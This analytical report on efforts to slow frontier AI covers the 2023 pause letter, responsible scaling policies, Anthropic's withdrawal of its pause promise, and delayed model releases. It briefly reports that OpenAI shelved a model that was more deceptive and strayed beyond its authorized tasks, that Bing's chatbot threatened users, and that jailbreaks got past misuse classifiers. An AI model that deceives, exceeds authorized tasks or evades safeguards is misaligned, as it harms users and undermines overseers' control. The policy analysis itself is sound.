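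Tegmark said this six months later, when he already knew the outcome. In the March 2023 FAQ, the organisers had called it their "central hope" that the companies would pause and coordinate, and argued that a public commitment by all labs would relieve the pressure on each. The two accounts are compatible, since the organisers could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but they differ a good deal in emphasis. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported a similar shift in Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who by September was talking about "slowing down" AI and no longer about a six-month pause.

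The letter prompted public discussion, but the spread of ChatGPT and the recent release of GPT-4 also gave people reasons to worry. A single poll cannot show that the letter changed anyone's mind.

Some critics thought the publicity did harm, and accused the signatories of exaggerating what current models could do. The organisers answered that AI systems were already competitive with humans at many tasks, and that it was prudent to assume more powerful ones were coming. That answer has held up well, though it does not address Habryka's worry from 2022 that warnings about powerful AI make people want to build it. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a commercial interest in avoiding a pause, but the letter did depend on developers'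 goodwill, since nobody could enforce it.

### From the letter to Bletchley and the executive order

Within eight months of the letter, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and the United States issued an executive order on AI. Both partly matched what the organisers wanted, but it is much less clear that either government acted because of the letter.

In their FAQ, the organisers documented one direct link. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to urge its member states to adopt its AI ethics principles faster. The evidence linking the letter to the summit is mostly timing. Aguirre told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British process and considered it the best bet for slowing AI down, but he was supporting a process already under way. By then, the Center for AI Safety had also published an open letter about the risk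 of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign, so ministers in the summer of 2023 had several possible reasons to hold a summit. British and American government papers from that spring might show which of these reasons influenced the decision.

At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The signatories included China, whose participation Aguirre had called "absolutely critical". The declaration set no limit on training. Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Further summits followed in Seoul and, in February 2025, in Paris. The Paris hosts put much more weight on investment, and the American and British governments declined to sign the closing statement. Britain renamed the institute the AI Security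 Institute that same month.

President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Operators of very large computing clusters had to report them too. These rules resemble the letter's request for "oversight and tracking" of powerful systems and large pools of compute, but AI policy experts had been discussing such measures for some time. The threshold was nearly five times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so a company could train a considerably stronger model without reporting it. Companies could also train models above the threshold as long as they reported them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

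It therefore seems unlikely that either measure delayed a frontier model by much, even if the letter deserves full credit for both. Bletchley's more lasting product was a public institute that tests models, which could help justify a later delay. Aguirre was dissatisfied with the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies in the meantime. He said China's requirement that developers get approval before releasing chatbots showed that governments could slow AI down if they wanted to. However, China's rule directly slows only the release of finished models.

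### The 2025 superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter, it sets no fixed period and does not use GPT-4 as a benchmark, but someone would still have to decide when a system counts as superintelligent and when scientists agree.

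The coalition was broader than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and several religious leaders. The institute's count of signatures has since reached 134,015, more than four times the number it now gives for the pause letter. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark overstated this result when he said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because people who did not choose the status quo may have been unsure or wanted only some regulation.

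Since no company had built superintelligence, the statement did not require anyone to stop anything in 2025, and any delay would have to come from a law or treaty. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill close to what both texts asked for. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and does not connect it to the statement.

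Company leaders have also endorsed a slower pace. Amodei, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all did so within nine hours on 12 September 2026, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman, who had found the 2023 letter short on technical nuance, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Berkowitz doubts that they all mean the same thing by "slow". The institute has continued to press for action. When world leaders called at the United Nations for a slower race, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed this but wanted practical solutions. Days later, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

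The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement may have prepared people for this change of mood. But the models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, and many of the people now calling for restraint might have done so without any petition. The bills with the most serious backing in Congress are closer to the reforms listed in the 2023 letter than to the pause or the prohibition. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

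## Case record: developers' promises to pause if safeguards fell behind

No developer is known to have stopped or delayed training before the end of 2025 to keep a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic came closest in May 2025, when it finished new safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and launched the model with them. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and the employee who led that change thought keeping it might have required a pause lasting years. The promises did lead to better protection against misuse, and lawmakers have since copied parts of them.

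### How a conditional pause works

METR helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. Its staff wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that they expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and intended these policies as a first step.

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level up. The rule had four steps:

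1. Anthropic set a capability threshold. A model would need ASL-3 if, for example, it made a catastrophic attack substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.
2. It tested for those capabilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. (Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power.)
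3. It listed the safeguards each level required. Security against theft had to be in place before training continued, and protections against misuse before anyone used the model.
4. If a test triggered and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic had to stop.

In the central clause, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. The "and/or" matters for buying time because weak security would have delayed development, while weak protection against misuse would have delayed only release.

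A model could also become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic aimed to make the tests trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. Suppose that danger begins at 600 units and the test triggers at 100. A model that falls just short of the trigger, at 99 units, would next be tested at 396, about a third below the danger level. But in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it had no technique for predicting the buffer confidently. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

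If a model triggered a test, Anthropic would first work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a better one, update the policy and continue training. If the model was close to the danger level, Anthropic had to pause training until the safeguards were in place. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

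Anthropic could also rewrite the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors. The company could loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. But Anthropic stated in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its language models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

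### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. A high score therefore delayed a model's release but not its development. A revision in April 2025 kept this division, requiring safeguards before release for models with "High" capability and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability.

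Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, built around "critical capability levels". If a model triggered an early warning before the right protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or run more precise tests to make sure the model had not reached the level itself. It was less specific than Anthropic about which of these it would do.

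Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies added exceptions to their promises that depended on what rivals did. In October, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI disclosed the change publicly and that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

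These exceptions are reasonable for each individual company, since a pause that hands the lead to someone less careful may not make anyone safer. But together they mean that a single developer near the frontier without serious safeguards can release all the others from their promises. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, a practice that the Seoul commitments of May 2024 encouraged.

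### The nearest case: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing for ASL-3 well before it needed to, outlining its planned safeguards in October 2024. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model, whether or not that model required them. Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 on 22 May, less than three months later. It had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but could no longer rule this out.

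Anthropic had to make the model hard to misuse for building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its main defense was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At launch, they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past the defenses, and had staff ready to fix them within days or weeks. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. For instance, two people had to authorize access, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy a file as large as a frontier model unnoticed.

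According to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), staff across Anthropic had to build the classifiers into its products, deal with customers whose legitimate requests had been blocked, and make sure partners who sold access to Claude followed the same rules. Karnofsky advised Anthropic on the policy before joining full-time in January 2025, and later led its revision. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very much like the RSP, but he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

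The running costs are easier to estimate. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of serving some models. If a developer used as many chips to serve users as to train models, and took that 5% out of its training, it would fall roughly two weeks behind, since training compute grows about fourfold a year. This is an upper guess for one company and doesn't measure any delay to the frontier as a whole. Anthropic could instead have raised its prices or rented more chips.

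There is no sign that Anthropic delayed the launch. Neither of its accounts from May 2025 mentions a delay, and the available evidence suggests that it relaxed the safeguards to fit the schedule. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the launch. The standard had previously exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version exempted all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company working for a state. Anthropic argued that for these weapons the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the classifiers, and that few employees could steal a model. This may be right, but critics noticed that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Karnofsky writes that some staff had understood ASL-3 to include protection against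 their own most skilled colleagues, which he calls unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". If Anthropic had insisted on that reading, it would probably have had to postpone Claude Opus 4.

An earlier promise had also lapsed by then. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define its tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, saying that thresholds do not come in neat levels. Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), later accused it of abandoning the promise. By then, Anthropic had defined two higher thresholds and tested Claude Opus 4 against both, but it had not worked out in any detail the safeguards they would require. Had it kept to the 2023 wording, it might have needed to finish more of that work before continuing to train.

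The other two companies' nearest cases were similar. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, again as a precaution, and launched it with extra safeguards. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered its early warning for cyberattacks, and it sped up work on protections while continuing to offer the model.

A short pause could have gone unreported, because no company had to disclose one. Anthropic's original policy required it to stop training while it analyzed a worrying test result, which might take only days. A long pause would be harder to hide, and a company that advertises its caution would have little reason to hide it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, and remarks that "this situation has not yet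 arisen".

The lack of a pause does not in itself mean the policy failed. A company that finishes its safeguards on time has complied with the policy, and the threat of having to stop training may have made it start early. But if the safeguards are ready on time, training continues without a pause, so the policy buys almost no time.

### How Anthropic withdrew the promise

The next thresholds were much harder to prepare for. Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing development, "potentially for years", or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

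It was also getting harder to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, an ability that would have triggered further requirements. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

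| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What rivals' behavior could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Nothing, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | For highly capable models, if it had a clear lead or if all close rivals had strong safeguards | Whether the commitment applies at all |
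| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | The same |

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, the company separated its own commitments from its recommendations for all developers. It promised to keep its ASL-3 protections, but moved the more demanding measures, including security against state-backed thieves, to the recommendations and said it could not commit to following them alone.

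Anthropic also promised two new documents. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public but nonbinding goals, such as ambitious research projects on security. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it has to explain that reasoning, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.

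Anthropic still says it would have to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a close rival is careless, or when Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. The leading US companies are so close together that this is probably the usual situation.

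By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1, it clarified that it was free to pause even when the policy did not require it to. It also had trouble defining a highly capable model. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, compute and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years' growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

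Anthropic specified in July that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. METR found a rough doubling of pace at Anthropic, which suggests that this condition could soon matter, if it does not already. But Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, so its figure is not directly comparable with METR's.

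Anthropic's only known training delay, a postponement of at least six weeks that Amodei revealed in 2026, came when the company no longer had a general promise to pause. The delay fits Karnofsky's view that a developer can choose to slow down without committing to it in advance, though this is only one case, and the company may have felt more pressure to be careful by then.

### Anthropic's reasons

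Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. The first was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude now passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished, though AI labor might shorten the wait.

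Anthropic's second reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Third, it said no company could put some of the higher safeguards in place alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

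Karnofsky gives another reason, which is less flattering to the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would be very damaging and, he thought, would bring little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But this pressure is a serious problem for any conditional pause in which the developer decides whether it has to pause, and the problem gets worse as the pause gets longer.

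He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. As long as the evidence is ambiguous, he expects other companies to treat it as an opportunity and the public to see Anthropic as alarmist. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have moved others to act. It is hard to know who is right because nobody has tried. If others had not acted, a pause of several years at Anthropic would have delayed the frontier by a few months at most, since OpenAI or Google would soon have reached the same point.

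### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics have good evidence that Anthropic encouraged people to rely on the pause clause. The company called the clause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. Mowshowitz quotes this exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and says people based decisions on such assurances. Oliver Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, which stood at about 0% by April 2026.

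Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, he argues that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Hubinger replies that he said only that the policy made the lines clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. He adds that the plan always depended heavily on governments turning such policies into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

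Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed revisions, and that he had written about escape clauses from the start. He has seen few specific examples of people making important plans because of the promise to pause. But he grants that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct this impression. Anthropic dropped the promise before invoking the exception for rivals, so the exception does not settle the dispute in its favor.

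It seems fair to say that Anthropic broke a promise, though it followed its own procedure for doing so. Several critics nonetheless think it was right to. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz prefers an open withdrawal to a quiet violation later. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. People who expected the 2023 promise to buy time in the late 2020s now have reason to expect much less.

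### Safeguards and laws instead of delay

Karnofsky's main defense is that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that lawmakers could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's modest expectations in 2023 support him. Some evidence about Anthropic's intentions counts against his account. The company's original policy included a plan to finance a pause, which suggests that someone thought one might happen. Karnofsky had also written of commitments to "delay AI deployment and/or development" if needed, although he mentioned exceptions for rivals in the same piece.

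The policy did fairly well at improving safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers are probably its best result, and some other companies have adopted similar ones. The policy's effect on security is less clear. Karnofsky thinks it increased investment in security, but worries that staff concentrated on protecting model weights and neglected many smaller weaknesses.

Three sets of rules grew partly out of these frameworks:

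- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it closer to California's disclosure rules.
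- The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to continue developing or offering a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

Of the three, only the EU code includes anything like a conditional pause, and it lets the developer choose the criteria. SB 53 holds companies to what they publish, which could make their promises firmer but also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework, so its RSP remains voluntary.

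None of these rules can have delayed frontier AI much before 2026. The two American laws were not yet in force, and the European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026. The rules are also unlikely to cause much delay later. Karnofsky observes that politicians find it much easier to require what companies already do, and care a lot about not slowing the industry. If so, turning voluntary practices into law mainly stops careless companies from falling behind on safety. The federal bills under discussion in December 2026 would go further by letting the government block dangerous models.

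Habryka thinks the pursuit of conditional pause promises took effort that could have gone into slowing AI directly. He guesses that safety advocates moved about 60% of their talent and funding into testing models and developing commitments based on the results, instead of asking governments to limit training. Another commenter thought this was overstated, and Karnofsky has seen almost no political support for such limits. Without that support, the work on commitments may have lost little time, since a push for limits would have failed too.

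Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

### A later test: GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest example of a safety standard stopping a frontier model comes from OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within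 its authorized tasks.

Under the mechanism that Anthropic described in 2023, a developer whose model became too capable for the available safeguards would wait until the safeguards caught up. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra was somewhat different. The model behaved too badly, and OpenAI moved on to another model instead of waiting for safeguards to catch up.

That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so users waited at most two months longer for a new model than OpenAI had planned. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which is easy to believe in this case. But OpenAI had already reached GPT-6.1 Astra's level of capability by September, when the model was far enough along for full safety testing. The public record does not show whether work on its successor slowed down or sped up.

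## Case record: delayed releases and agreements between developers

There is no public record of developers agreeing to slow the training of a frontier model between 2022 and 2025, but two developers delayed releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it, and Anthropic kept the first version of Claude private for most of 2022. Anthropic's delay may have postponed the commercial race over chatbots by a few months, but it probably delayed the frontier by less. Developers' later joint commitments mostly concerned testing, security and disclosure.

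### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further improvements before the launch. Buying time was explicitly one of several reasons, as the company was concerned about "acceleration risk", the danger that a race would lower safety standards and bring advanced AI sooner.

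OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched in March without the further delay.

OpenAI was still improving GPT-4 during the six months before its release, so it is a stretch to say that the company held back a finished product. Staff spent part of that time training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The launch version could also handle longer texts and solve some problems better than the versions outside testers had tried. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, threatened some of its users, so the model may not have been ready much earlier. Even a company unconcerned about an AI race would have needed several of those months to prepare the model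 for release.

While GPT-4 was still unreleased, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using the weaker GPT-3.5. According to Altman, the company had not started training GPT-5, but nothing suggests that this was because GPT-4 had not been released.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo says in *Inside Anthropic* (TIME, 2024) that training finished that summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

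At the time, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them. In a February 2026 podcast interview, Amodei said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" (transcript from The Singju Post, 2026). He thought the world had "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

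*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from the Georgetown research center CSET, treats Anthropic's decision as a costly signal, an action that others find credible because whoever takes it gives something up. The paper, co-written by an OpenAI board member, says the decision showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause. But Anthropic didn't explain the decision publicly until March 2023, when the race had already begun. The decision may have made Anthropic's later promises more believable, but it can hardly have reassured most of its rivals in 2022.

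Some rivals may have known about Claude anyway. Amodei says "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful such models were. Some critics suspect that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because its staff had heard about Claude or seen a demonstration, though there is no public proof. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had feared a rival would release a chatbot first. If so, keeping Claude private did not remove the pressure Anthropic was worried about.

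Even if Amodei is right that Anthropic delayed the race by a few months, it would have delayed later models by less. Suppose the race made AI progress 25% faster and Anthropic postponed it by four months. In those four months, developers made four months' worth of progress at the pre-race pace, but with the race they would have made five. At the faster pace, making up the missing month's worth takes a little over three weeks, so later models would arrive that much later. If the race doubled the pace of progress, the delay would be two months.

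Anthropic kept improving its models throughout. It published a new training method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022, and released Claude 2 four months after the first Claude.

### How a late release can slow development

A company that withholds a model earns nothing from it and may be unable to afford the next one. Perrigo writes that the decision to hold Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but the loss does not seem to have slowed the company for long. Investors were willing to pay for training long before Anthropic's sales could cover it, and by mid-2024 the company had raised more than $7 billion. Claude 3 was by some measures the best public model when it came out.

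A company that delays a release also learns less from users, who reveal which tasks its model fails at and how people get around its safeguards. Developers can train later models on some of those users' conversations. OpenAI started collecting this kind of information from ChatGPT's users about three and a half months before Anthropic released Claude.

Delaying a release probably affects rivals most. From a release, rivals learn that a method works and that customers want the result, and they can study or copy the model's answers. Withholding a model may therefore slow a company's followers more than the company itself. This delays the frontier only if those followers would otherwise have passed the leader or pushed it to move faster.

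Delaying a release can also bring the next model forward by leaving more chips free for training. A short delay might well speed up development at a well-funded company with too few chips.

### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT showed that a developer could start a race without releasing its best model. OpenAI presented it as a modest research preview, and business customers already had access to the underlying model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI was delaying the release of GPT-4 at the time, partly to avoid accelerating AI development, but releasing ChatGPT undid much of what the delay was supposed to achieve.

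Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and the company announced a test version of its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI the month before. Victor reported in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that legal reviews for Bard could now take a day, and that features that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week.

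This weakened the case for holding back alone, because one developer's delay is effective only until another developer launches. Suppose four developers could each release a chatbot, and each independently has an 80% chance of waiting six months. The chance that all four wait is 41%. After ChatGPT, developers also had much less to protect by waiting, since investors and rivals already knew what a chatbot could do. Amodei calls the situation in 2022 "a one-time overhang".

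He also compared the decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. This is more pessimistic than Grace's game from 2022, in which each player does best by copying the other. Anthropic's experience fits the prisoner's dilemma, at least commercially. The obvious remedy in either game is an agreement.

### What developers promised together

| Undertaking | Main promises | Anything about pace? | Who checks? |
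|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Yes, OpenAI would leave the race | OpenAI |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models before release, protect weights, share information about risks, help users recognize AI-made content | No | No official body |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Support safety research and share good practice | No | The forum's members |
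| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish risk thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed them | Only if safeguards fail | Mostly the companies themselves |

OpenAI's charter promise comes closest to an agreement about pace, though no other developer was a party to it. OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case and could decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. It is also unclear whether this would have bought time, since the leader would have had one fewer competitor but also OpenAI's help.

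OpenAI never invoked the clause, and the new principles it published in April 2026 leave it out, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman had recently written that the answer to the lure of AGI was to share the technology widely, "and for no one to have the ring", which is hard to reconcile with the clause's commitment to help one project finish first. OpenAI left the clause out just as it was becoming relevant. Two months later, Amodei said that Anthropic was "very far ahead" on model quality. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) still requires OpenAI to publish its charter, but that is much weaker than requiring OpenAI to follow it.

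Seven companies made the White House commitments at first, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. The average score was about half of the available points. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that keeps good security secret would also score zero, so the security scores are better evidence of whether outsiders can check the promise than of whether companies kept it. Full compliance would have delayed a release by however long the tests took.

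Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has funded research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Members promised few specific actions, so a compliance review would have little to check.

The Seoul commitments went further, since they covered development as well as release. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had reached them. Signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks that year, compared with 20 signatories. xAI had only a draft in February and then missed its own deadline for the final version. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledge by releasing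 Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests.

### Antitrust law or lack of trust?

Antitrust law gave American developers a reason to be careful about agreeing to delay releases. US courts generally treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose, and a joint delay could look much like one. Even a safety motive might not protect it. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem.

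In a June 2023 submission to the US Commerce Department, Anthropic (2023) asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits, saying this would reduce legal uncertainty. It did so during the six months when the pause letter's signatories wanted developers to stop.

However, antitrust law cannot explain the whole record. It generally allows competitors to lobby together for regulation, so developers who wanted a slowdown but feared lawsuits could have asked the government to impose one. Instead, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have required safety precautions but no general slowdown. There is also no public evidence that lawyers stopped a specific plan to delay, though this absence is only weak evidence because companies rarely publish their legal advice.

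The case for distrust is better documented. In the interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (June 2026), Amodei said he left OpenAI because of "dishonesty" and because he could not trust the company. But he rejected the idea that nobody in the industry trusts anybody. He has known Hassabis for 15 years and said their companies "swap safety ideas all the time". He wants the trustworthy developers to adopt high standards together, so that the others look bad unless they follow.

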